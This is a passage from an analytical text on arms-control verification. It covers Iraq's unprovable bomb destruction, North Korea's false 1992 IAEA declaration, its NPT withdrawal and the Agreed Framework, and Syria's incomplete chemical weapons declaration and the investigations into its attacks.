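Iraq hid its biological bombs from inspectors and destroyed them in secret, so it could not later prove its account of them, even if it was true. It eventually declared that it had made 157 and destroyed them all. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed at least 132. The other 25 could be fragments that nobody had dug up, or bombs that never existed, because the evidence for the original total was also poor. In a taped meeting in November 1995, Aziz told Saddam that the inspectors had proved a total of 200. Before the war, inspectors could not rule out that some bombs were still hidden. If Iraq had destroyed the bombs in front of UNSCOM in 1991, a signed count would have settled how many there were and whether any remained.

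Iraq's truthful admissions in 1995, after Kamel's defection, also damaged its credibility. The CIA's 2004 review found that they strengthened the Western view of Iraq as a skilled deceiver. They suggested that Iraq confessed only when caught and would have other secrets still undiscovered. This was a reasonable inference from its conduct since 1991, but it was a mistake to treat it as proof that weapons still existed. Analysts also remembered how badly their agencies had underestimated Iraq before the Gulf War. Another CIA review, later declassified, attributed the error, in Time's summary, to a belief that Saddam must still be lying because he had lied before.

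Once analysts held that belief, even attempts to comply could look like concealment. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented an intercepted conversation to the UN as proof of obstruction. In it, one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. A Pentagon study of captured records later concluded that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the conversation, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. The Iraqi army had been clearing out leftovers of the old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing forbidden.

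A fuller Iraqi account might not have prevented the invasion. President George W. Bush said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go, and in March 2003 he said privately that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. The missing records made the case for war easier to make, but they were not the only reason for it. Iraqi scientists also distrusted the inspectors' motives. After the invasion, American officers brought a former UN inspector to question captured scientists about the old gaps in their accounts. The scientists were surprised that he still wanted to know, because they had always assumed the questions were a pretext.

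## North Korea's safeguards violations and its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In May 1992, North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA for the first time. By July, the agency's analysts had found that the declaration did not match their measurements. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine two sites that might have shown how much plutonium it had left out, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States kept it in the treaty and halted its plutonium production for eight years. The deal broke down in late 2002, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

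### The treaty's bargain and North Korea's late start

The NPT allows the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, to keep them, but requires these countries to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs.

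The treaty does not forbid non-nuclear-weapon states to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, although both processes can produce material for a bomb. They only have to declare the material and let inspectors account for it. A member can therefore lawfully come quite close to building a weapon, so other states depend heavily on the honesty of its declarations.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 December 1985. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, cites widespread reports that the Soviet Union had made this a condition for selling North Korea nuclear power reactors. The North Korean state news agency, KCNA (2003), later confirmed the condition. The Soviet Union never delivered the reactors.

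New members have 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. North Korea took more than six years, because it first wanted the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea and promise not to threaten the North with them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of American short-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad. In January 1992 the United States and South Korea called off Team Spirit, their large annual military exercise, and North Korea signed the agreement the same month. It took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. North Korea had been able to sign but was holding out for concessions, so this was not the innocent kind of delay that the managerial theory describes.

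During those years North Korea built a plutonium industry at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. A reactor there, usually called the 5-megawatt reactor after its electrical output, started up in 1986. Around 1987 North Korea began building a large plant for separating plutonium, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. In 1989 the operators shut the reactor down for about 70 days, long enough to replace between half and all of its fuel. No inspectors were present, because a 1977 agreement let the IAEA visit only a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and one related facility.

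### Correct declarations and complete ones

Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013), in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, distinguish between the correctness and completeness of a state's declaration. It is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has listed everything. Traditional safeguards were good at checking correctness. As of 2013, Christensen and colleagues knew of no documented case in which a state had diverted bomb material from a plant under safeguards. But Iraq's secret enrichment work before 1991 took place at sites it never declared.

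After that failure the IAEA began checking whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and North Korea was the first hard case under an ordinary safeguards agreement. The agency's standard agreement already allowed a special inspection if the information a state provided was not enough for the agency to do its work, but the IAEA had never tried to use this right at an undeclared site.

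The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, was meant to make such access less exceptional. It lets inspectors take environmental samples outside declared plants and visit undeclared sites they suspect of nuclear work. Each state has to accept the protocol separately, and 117 had brought it into force by 2013. The protocol came too late for the dispute with North Korea, where inspectors had to rely on the special inspection and on what they could learn at the declared plants.

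### How the samples contradicted the declaration

North Korea's declaration of 4 May 1992 was in some ways surprisingly open. It listed the 5-megawatt reactor, a fuel factory, the Radiochemical Laboratory, and 50- and 200-megawatt reactors that were still under construction. North Korea also presented about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. It said it had extracted this from a few damaged fuel rods in a single reprocessing campaign in 1990 and had separated no more.

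Reprocessing leaves evidence that inspectors can use to test such a claim. In a reactor, some of the fuel's uranium turns into plutonium, and the mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel stays in. Workers then dissolve the fuel and chemically separate the plutonium, leaving highly radioactive waste. Plutonium and waste from the same reprocessing campaign should therefore match each other and the reactor's operating records.

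The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes two discrepancies between North Korea's declaration and its nuclear material. The plutonium's composition did not match what the declared fuel would have produced. The plutonium and the waste also did not match each other, so they could not both have come from the single reprocessing campaign North Korea had declared.

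Analysts can also work out when somebody separated a sample of plutonium. One of the isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years and decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so newly separated plutonium contains almost none, and then more builds up at a known rate. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for every remaining atom of plutonium-241, and *t* is the number of years since separation, then:

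*R* = 2^(*t*/14) − 1, or *t* = 14 × log₂(1 + *R*)

If a laboratory tests a sample in mid-1992 and finds 104 americium atoms for every 1,000 atoms of plutonium-241, *R* is 0.104. That gives an age of almost exactly two years, so the separation took place in mid-1990. Other separation dates would give clearly different ratios.

| Date of separation | Age in mid-1992 | Americium-241 atoms per 1,000 plutonium-241 atoms |
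|---|---:|---:|
| Mid-1991 | 1 year | 51 |
| Mid-1990 | 2 years | 104 |
| Mid-1989 | 3 years | 160 |

The formula ignores the decay of the americium itself, which is negligible over a few years. It also assumes that the original separation removed all the americium. If a sample mixes plutonium from two campaigns, the result falls between their dates, so analysts need several samples from different places. But plutonium from one campaign cannot have three different ages.

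According to Christensen and colleagues, the IAEA's samples pointed to at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and North Korea seems to have been surprised by how much the agency could learn from the samples. If so, it let the inspectors take them because it misjudged what they would find.

The analysis showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing, which depended mostly on how much fuel the operators had removed in 1989. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) gives the plutonium in a full load of the reactor's fuel as about 8 kilograms. An outside estimate from 1994, which Christensen and colleagues cite, went as high as 14 kilograms, enough for two or more bombs. The IAEA told North Korea only that it could not rule out additional plutonium, whether grams or kilograms.

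North Korea violated its NPT obligations by putting its safeguards agreement into force years late, and then by leaving material and past work out of its declaration. The agreement plainly required a report on all nuclear material, so ambiguous rules do not explain the omission. Separating the plutonium was not in itself a breach of the treaty.

### The camouflaged sites and the refused inspection

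The missing waste could have settled how much plutonium North Korea had made. Waste contains the by-products of all the fuel a plant has dissolved, so its quantity and composition show roughly how much fuel went in. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores and that North Korea had left out of its declaration. Fischer writes that North Korea had disguised the structures with planted trees and other camouflage.

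IAEA officials briefly visited one of the two sites in September 1992 and saw part of what seemed to be a one-storey building under military control. They later learned that it had an underground level, which nobody had shown them. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the site was military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. It also objected to the agency's use of information from another country. The agency replied that its own samples had first raised the doubts, that it could not ignore relevant information just because it came from another country, and that military sites were not exempt from inspection.

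These exchanges went on for months and included meetings in Vienna and Pyongyang. They resembled the jawboning that Chayes and Chayes recommend, but North Korea chose open defiance when its explanations failed.

On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, endorsed the request on 25 February without a vote and asked Blix to report within a month. The United States and South Korea had meanwhile resumed the Team Spirit exercise. North Korea declared a "state of semi-war", said it could not receive inspectors in such conditions, and on 12 March gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

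In its withdrawal statement, which the IAEA attached to its report, North Korea argued that if it opened one military site, the Americans would demand another the next day. The worry had some basis, since North Korea was still formally at war with the United States, and American officials later admitted using the UN inspections in Iraq to collect intelligence. But Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples. North Korea's minister of atomic energy answered that special inspections "could not be a matter of discussion".

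On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. It also found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The Board did not say that North Korea had a bomb or how much plutonium it was hiding, and did not need to, because refusing the inspectors was itself a breach. This kind of rule is valuable when a government controls all the evidence, because the government cannot escape a finding of breach by hiding that evidence.

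Other governments must still decide how to respond to a finding of a violation. On 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, but it imposed no penalty.

### The crisis over the reactor fuel

Under the NPT, a withdrawal takes effect three months after notice. On 11 June 1993, one day before North Korea's withdrawal was due to take effect, American negotiators persuaded it to suspend the withdrawal. In a joint statement, the United States gave assurances against the threat or use of force, including nuclear weapons. North Korea then claimed a "unique status", partly in the treaty and partly out of it. It let inspectors change the tapes and batteries in their cameras but obstructed most other work. The IAEA rejected this claim and said the whole safeguards agreement still applied. In December 1993, Blix reported that such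 limited visits no longer gave meaningful assurance even about the declared plants.

The operators claimed that they had removed little fuel from the reactor in 1989. Inspectors could test this by measuring radiation from selected rods to see whether the fuel was still the original load from 1986. If it was newer, the operators had probably taken out a whole load and could have extracted kilograms of plutonium from it. The test required knowing where in the reactor each rod had been, because fuel near the centre burns faster than fuel at the edge. In spring 1994 the operators unloaded the reactor quickly and mixed up the rods. Christensen and colleagues think they did this deliberately to destroy the information. Blix said that the agency's ability to resolve the question had been "seriously eroded".

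Christensen and colleagues later calculated whether another technology could have supplied the lost evidence. Reactors give off antineutrinos, particles that no practical shield can stop, and their number and energies depend on the reactor's power and the plutonium in its fuel. The researchers ran simulations that assumed only the access inspectors had in those years, and found that detectors of about five tonnes near the reactors could have revealed with high confidence whether North Korea had replaced the fuel in 1989.

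Such detectors would have been much less useful for finding the hidden waste, because inspectors would still have needed permission to get close to it. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security*, finding the waste from a full load of fuel takes one to two tonne-years of measurement at a distance of 25 metres, or a few months with a five-tonne detector. At 100 metres, interference from the working reactor raises this to 50 to 200 tonne-years, or 10 to 40 years with the same detector.

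The fuel unloaded in 1994 also contained enough plutonium for several bombs. On 10 June the IAEA suspended most of its technical assistance to North Korea, which then withdrew from the agency. The United States proposed sanctions that would gradually tighten, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. On 17 June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang to meet North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, who offered to freeze the nuclear programme if the United States met some of his demands. Kim died in July, but the negotiations continued under his son, Kim Jong Il.

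### The Agreed Framework of 1994

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze the 5-megawatt reactor, the Radiochemical Laboratory, the fuel factory and the construction of the two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. The fuel from the reactor was packed into cans with American equipment and stored under the agency's surveillance. North Korea stayed in the NPT and was eventually to dismantle the frozen plants.

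In return, the United States promised to organise a consortium to build two large light-water reactors in North Korea, with a target date of 2003. This type of reactor is harder to use for weapons and would have made North Korea dependent on foreign fuel. The estimated cost was $4 billion, of which South Korea was to pay more than half. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. Both governments were to ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations, and the United States was to give formal assurances that it would not threaten North Korea with nuclear weapons.

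Each side was to act in stages, so that neither had to trust the other with everything at once. The most important delay concerned the old plutonium. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its 1992 declaration, or open the two suspected waste sites, until workers had completed a significant part of the reactor project, but it had to do so before the key nuclear components arrived. In practice, this delayed inspection by at least five to seven years.

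Fischer thinks the United States decided that it could accept uncertainty about the plutonium North Korea had already made, but not the production of more, even though North Korea could lawfully have continued production under safeguards if it had declared everything. The IAEA was unhappy with the arrangement because it had failed, at least for the time being, to secure its first special inspection of an undeclared site, and because the country it had found in breach was about to receive two modern reactors.

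North Korea also did little to prepare for the postponed inspection. The IAEA held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea but made no progress on the main issues. In September 2000 the agency calculated that it would need three to four years to check the 1992 declaration, but North Korea would not discuss a programme of work, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

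### The uranium charge and the end of the freeze

By 2002 the reactor project was years behind schedule. Workers poured the first concrete that August, and the first key nuclear components were not due until mid-2005. In October an American delegation led by James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The US government then announced that the North Koreans had admitted to the programme.

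North Korea denied having made any such admission. Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that North Korea called the charge a fabrication and said it had told the Americans only that it was entitled to nuclear weapons if they violated the 1994 agreement. The IAEA faxed North Korea twice asking for an explanation and got no reply. Its inspectors could not check the charge because they were monitoring the frozen plants at Yongbyon and had no access to the rest of the country. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a large working centrifuge plant. The plant makes it very likely that the United States was right about an enrichment programme in 2002, but it does not show how far the programme had advanced by then.

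In November 2002 the consortium suspended the oil deliveries. North Korea announced in December that it was ending the freeze. Between 22 and 24 December it cut the IAEA's seals and disabled the surveillance equipment at the reactor, the fuel store and the reprocessing plant, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it was leaving the NPT at once.

The suspension of oil shipments was a response to a uranium programme of unknown size, and it gave North Korea a reason, or at least an excuse, to restart a plutonium programme that could supply weapons much sooner. The canned fuel was still at Yongbyon, and the CIA had estimated that it contained enough plutonium for several weapons, in addition to the one or two North Korea might already have been able to make.

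### North Korea's own justification

In January 2003, KCNA set out North Korea's case that the United States had broken every agreement first. KCNA said the country had joined the NPT to obtain power reactors and escape the American nuclear threat, but had achieved neither. It said North Korea chose reactors that could run on natural uranium because it had its own uranium and graphite and could build them without foreign help. It also claimed that the IAEA then passed inspection results to Washington, which invented the "inconsistencies" as an excuse to search military bases.

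KCNA complains that under the Agreed Framework the reactor contract came almost eight months late, the oil arrived irregularly, and Washington did not substantially ease its sanctions until September 1999. It also says that the United States never gave the promised assurance against nuclear attack. Instead, President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and his administration put it on a list of possible nuclear targets.

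Several of these complaints are fair. The reactors were very late. A leaked American policy review named North Korea among the countries that American nuclear forces should be ready to attack, although Kerr notes that it did not mention a pre-emptive nuclear strike. A government that feared an attack had less reason to give up its strongest deterrent.

But the complaints do not explain the false declaration of May 1992. North Korea made it just after the United States had announced the withdrawal of its short-range weapons and called off Team Spirit, steps that North Korea had said created the right conditions for safeguards. KCNA asserts that North Korean experts cleared up the inconsistencies scientifically, but does not explain the measurements. It also said in 2003 that North Korea's nuclear work would be limited "at the present stage" to producing electricity, but North Korea tested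 a bomb less than four years later.

### Was the withdrawal valid?

Article X of the NPT gives each party the right to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing party must give all other parties and the Security Council three months' notice that describes those events. No court or committee has to approve the reasons.

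One dispute is whether North Korea gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003 and said it would take effect the next day. It relied on its 1993 notice, which it had suspended with one day left to run. The treaty has no provision for suspending a notice. If North Korea had in effect revoked the first notice by staying in the treaty for almost ten years, it had to give a new one, and the earliest lawful withdrawal date was in April. This reading seems better, because other states need the notice period to respond, and one day gave them almost no time. But North Korea did not change course by the end of April, so the dispute over the date soon mattered little in practice.

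It is harder to say whether a state can use Article X to escape the consequences of its own violation. The text lets the withdrawing state judge whether extraordinary events justify its withdrawal, and it does not exclude a state that is in breach. North Korea cited American threats and the IAEA's demands as such events. The IAEA had made those demands because North Korea's declaration was false, and it seems perverse that a government could justify leaving a treaty by citing the discovery that it had broken it.

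Nobody has ruled on either point. The IAEA is not a party to the NPT and says it cannot decide which states belong to the treaty. Its fact sheet records no agreed statement on North Korea's status by the parties, the Security Council, or the treaty's three depositary governments. When the parties met in spring 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that they would not have to decide whether to display it. Security Council Resolution 1718, adopted after the 2006 test, was equally ambiguous, demanding both that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and that it return to the treaty.

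The uncertainty matters in practice because safeguards agreements under the NPT last only as long as a state remains a member. A violator that leaves can claim that inspectors no longer have the right to enter. It may also keep the plants and knowledge it acquired as a member.

Governments have discussed several ways to make leaving the treaty less attractive. In Resolution 1887 of September 2009, the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also promised to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay, and encouraged exporters to insist on the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer leaves. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, has proposed going further by having the Council decide in advance that if the IAEA finds a state in breach and the state then withdraws, its nuclear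 material and plants must stay under safeguards that do not expire.

Holding states legally responsible for old violations would change fairly little, since under general treaty law withdrawal does not cancel obligations that a state has already broken. A standing rule like Goldschmidt's could save time in a crisis, because the Council would not first have to argue about whether the withdrawal was legal. But the Council would have to adopt the rule without a veto, and somebody would still have to enforce it against a government that had expelled inspectors. A right to take back exports would have achieved little at Yongbyon, where North Korea had built the important reactors itself. In February 2003 the IAEA's Board reported North Korea's further breaches to the Council, which expressed "concern" in April but imposed sanctions only after the nuclear test in October 2006.

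### Did the 1994 deal fail?

The Agreed Framework held back North Korea's plutonium programme, though it failed to disarm the country. For eight years inspectors confirmed that the small reactor and the reprocessing plant stood idle. That reactor could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, according to a congressional estimate that Kerr cites. Fischer estimates that the 50-megawatt reactor, which North Korea had expected to finish in 1995, could have made 40 to 50 kilograms a year, enough for five to ten warheads. If it had run at that rate from 1996 to 2002, North Korea would have had plutonium for another 35 to 70 warheads by the time the freeze ended.

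That figure is an upper estimate, because a new reactor may start late and run below capacity. Even a fraction of it would have given North Korea a larger arsenal than it could have had in 2003. The deal had a lasting effect on the two big reactors, which were still unfinished when inspectors returned in 2007.

The deal's American critics said from the beginning that North Korea was getting too much. It would receive modern reactors, oil and progress towards diplomatic recognition in exchange for giving up some obsolete plants and stopping work it should never have started. They also warned that other states might learn that cheating is rewarded. These objections were reasonable, and the secret uranium programme later strengthened them. But Fischer observes that the critics had no credible alternative. The Security Council had shown little willingness to apply pressure, and the United States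 would have risked a war in which South Korea would have suffered first.

The agreement's main weakness was that it left North Korea with its old, hidden plutonium, the canned fuel and an intact reprocessing plant, so it could resume production quickly whenever it chose. Inspectors also monitored the freeze at only a handful of known sites, so the uranium programme could go ahead elsewhere. Postponing the difficult inspections made sense if relations were going to improve in the meantime, but the reactor project fell behind, and each government came to believe that the other was not keeping its promises.

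Nobody knows whether faster construction of the promised reactors would have persuaded North Korea to give up the option of building nuclear weapons. It may have wanted to keep that option whatever the United States did, or it may have started enriching uranium in case the United States broke its commitments. Either way, the plutonium freeze delayed a much larger arsenal at a fairly low cost.

A later agreement broke down in a similar way. In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees. Inspectors returned in July 2007 and confirmed that five facilities had shut down. In September 2008 North Korea had them remove their seals from the reprocessing plant, and in April 2009 it stopped all cooperation and the inspectors left.

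### The arsenal in 2026

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled around 60 nuclear warheads and had enough material for at least 90. They expect the stockpile to grow. Like all outside estimates, theirs depends partly on guesses about how much plutonium and enriched uranium North Korea has produced.

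Official figures are rare and do not agree. In August 2026, President Trump said that North Korea had 57 nuclear weapons. South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, then told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). He later said the figure came from a private research institute. The figures may differ partly because some estimates include material that North Korea could turn into weapons, as well as assembled weapons.

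The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources. In November 2026 it reported that North Korea was again expanding its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported that construction had been under way since mid-September and that the extension looked complete from the outside by late October. Satellite images cannot show how many centrifuges it contains.

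## Syria's chemical weapons before and after it joined the ban

Unlike North Korea, which left its treaty after inspectors asked for more access, Syria joined one and cheated while inspectors were at work. It accepted the ban on chemical weapons in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and over the next year it gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But President Bashar al-Assad's government kept part of its programme secret, and its air force went on attacking rebel-held towns with chlorine and the nerve agent sarin. Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start, but they did not find a large cache of hidden munitions until May 2026, seventeen months after rebels overthrew Assad.

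### What inspectors can check

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its members may not develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and a new member has 30 days to declare any weapons and production plants it has. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, then sends inspectors to count the declared weapons, seal the stores and watch the destruction. They also routinely visit civilian chemical plants. A 41-member Executive Council supervises the work, and a yearly conference of all the members has the final say. No state has a veto in either body.

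UN News' *Syria* (2025) reports that by 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared since 1997. That verification covers only what governments chose to declare.

Like the ban on biological weapons, the convention judges a toxic chemical largely by its intended use. Chlorine purifies drinking water, so Syria could lawfully keep it without declaring it as a weapon. Filling a bomb with chlorine violated the convention, but inspectors who found a cylinder of it at a waterworks would have had no violation to report.

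Challenge inspections can reach undeclared sites, but the suspected state can wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting inspectors inside the site's perimeter. The state may also cover equipment, put away papers and limit which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in other ways. Governments have been reluctant to use the procedure, partly because a search that finds nothing would help a state that had successfully hidden a violation.

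No government requested a challenge inspection in Syria under Assad. Inspectors already had a similar power under a special decision by the Executive Council. They could visit any site that another member named as part of the programme, unless the OPCW's director-general thought the visit unwarranted. Their main problems were finding out where to look and getting there safely during a civil war.

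### Ghouta and the American threat

Syria began building chemical weapons in the 1970s, mainly with Israel in mind. In July 2012, more than a year into the uprising against Assad, a Syrian spokesman acknowledged the arsenal and said the government would use it only against a foreign attack. The next month President Barack Obama warned that using or moving the weapons would cross a "red line".

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) gives an estimate of 1,400 dead, though other counts were much lower. A UN team already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations reached the suburbs five days after the attack. The team took samples from survivors and the ground, examined the rockets, and reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. It had no mandate to say who had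 fired the rockets.

The evidence pointed towards the government, which had a large sarin programme and rockets of the kind used in the attack, though Syria and Russia blamed the rebels. A separate UN human rights inquiry concluded in 2014 that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile.

Obama prepared to strike Syria, but the British parliament voted against taking part. Obama then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could still avoid an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to do it. Russia took up the idea the same day, and Syria accepted it.

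Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a plan in Geneva on 14 September. Syria joined the convention the same day, and its membership took full legal effect on 14 October, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a fast schedule for destroying the weapons, and the UN Security Council made it binding in Resolution 2118.

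In the resolution, the Security Council also promised measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria failed to comply or anybody in Syria used chemical weapons. But any such measures needed another resolution, which Russia could veto.

The Ghouta attack did not breach the Chemical Weapons Convention, because Syria was not yet a member. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which Syria had joined, dealt with wars between states, but by 2013 most governments thought customary law also prohibited using chemical weapons in civil wars. Syria promised to apply the convention from the day it joined, and from October it was fully bound. Every later chemical attack by its forces therefore violated the treaty, as did leaving any weapon out of its declaration.

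### What Syria gave up

Syria sent the OPCW a first list of its weapons in September 2013 and a formal declaration in October. B2's *First step in Syria's plan to dismantle chemical weapons* (2013) reported that the declaration included a general plan for destroying the weapons. The declaration covered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients that Syrian forces would have mixed into nerve agents shortly before use. According to the OPCW's 2026 count, it listed 26 locations and 27 production facilities.

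Under the convention, the Executive Council sets the timetable for a country that joined after 2007 (OPCW, 2025). It gave Syria until 1 November 2013 to disable its equipment for making and filling weapons, and until the middle of 2014 to get rid of everything else. This was very fast for a country at war, given that Russia and the United States had taken decades over their own stockpiles.

Syria met the first deadline. For the second, the Security Council allowed other governments to remove the chemicals from Syria, which the convention would normally forbid. Syrian crews drove them to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. The last declared chemicals left on 23 June 2014. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest.

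A joint OPCW-UN mission supervised the work inside Syria from October 2013 to September 2014 (Trapp 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*). Destroying the fixed buildings took several more years. The OPCW has since confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities and all the chemicals removed from Syria.

In July 2014 Kerry said on American television that the deal had got "100 percent of the chemical weapons out". The inspectors could confirm only that all the declared chemicals had gone, and the OPCW had already formed a team to find out whether Syria's declaration was complete.

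### How the declaration unravelled

The Declaration Assessment Team began work in April 2014. It took samples at sites Syria had declared, read the records the government produced, and interviewed the officials and scientists it made available. Nerve agents and the chemicals used to make them leave traces in pipes, tanks and soil. If a laboratory found traces that did not fit a building's declared history, the team asked Syria for an explanation and checked it against the other evidence. The IAEA had used much the same method to catch North Korea.

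By early 2015, samples from a military research site had shown traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX, although Syria had declared no such work there. In 2020, the OPCW concluded that Syria had made nerve agents or filled weapons with them at a plant it had declared as never used. The next year, the OPCW reported finding an undeclared chemical warfare agent in pure form in samples from large storage containers.

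By September 2021, Syria had changed its declaration 17 times in response to investigators' discoveries, and 20 issues were still unresolved, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The team eventually raised 26 issues and closed seven. The other 19, still open in May 2026, involved what the OPCW called "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

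Syria usually corrected its declaration after the inspectors had found something, much as Iraq had made its admissions in the 1990s. That pattern suggests deceit, although frequent amendments alone do not prove it. An honest government might also correct its records after losing papers and buildings in a war, and officials in a secret programme may know only their own part of it. But these difficulties cannot explain why Syria still had sarin to use in 2017. By then Assad's officials faced something like the Iraqi cheater's dilemma, since declaring the remaining sarin programme would have supported the charge that they had used sarin.

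Syria also obstructed the inspectors. From 2021 it refused a visa to the assessment team's leading technical expert, which held up the consultations for well over a year. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site it had declared as a production facility. It later said the strike had also destroyed two chlorine cylinders linked to a 2018 attack on the town of Douma. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders at another site about 60 kilometres away and had told Syria not to move them without permission.

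### Who could say who was responsible

Reports of chlorine attacks began in spring 2014, while Syria was still shipping out its declared chemicals. The OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether attackers had used toxic chemicals, but not to identify the attackers. This limit made it easier for Syria to accept the mission and for the OPCW's members to support it. It also meant the mission could confirm an attack without accusing anyone of a violation.

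In August 2015 the Security Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a body of the UN and the OPCW that could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted for it. In 2016 the Mechanism held Syrian government forces responsible for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. Witnesses had heard or seen helicopters before those attacks, and the rebels had none. The Mechanism also held the Islamic State, an armed jihadist group, responsible for an attack with mustard agent.

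| Investigators | Active | Could name the attacker? | Usual standard for a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission at Ghouta | 2013 | No | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Fact-Finding Mission | From 2014 | No | High confidence at first, later "reasonable grounds" |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015 to 2017 | Yes | Graded, from "sufficient" to "overwhelming" evidence |
| Investigation and Identification Team | From 2018 | Yes | "Reasonable grounds to believe" |

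None of these bodies was a court. "Reasonable grounds", a common standard for international inquiries, is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. It is enough to justify diplomatic pressure or further investigation, but a prosecutor would need to prove more about the individual pilots and commanders.

### The evidence from Khan Shaykhun

On the morning of 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. The Fact-Finding Mission could not visit safely, so its staff attended autopsies in Turkey, interviewed witnesses, and had laboratories test samples from victims and the ground. They concluded that the victims had been exposed to sarin or a very similar substance.

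The Joint Investigative Mechanism then examined who had released the sarin. Its experts thought an aircraft had dropped the bomb that made the crater in the road, and there was evidence that Syrian military aircraft had been close to the town at the time. Laboratories found that the sarin shared unusual by-products with samples of a key ingredient that Syria had surrendered in 2014. In October 2017 the Mechanism reported that it was "confident" the Syrian government was responsible.

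Russia criticized this report on several grounds. The investigators had never reached Khan Shaykhun. They had visited Shayrat, the air base from which the Americans said the aircraft had taken off, but took no samples there. Other people had collected the samples from the crater, so the OPCW could not vouch for their handling from the moment of collection. Hospital records listed 57 patients as admitted before the attack. Russia argued that rebels could have set off a bomb on the ground to provoke an American response.

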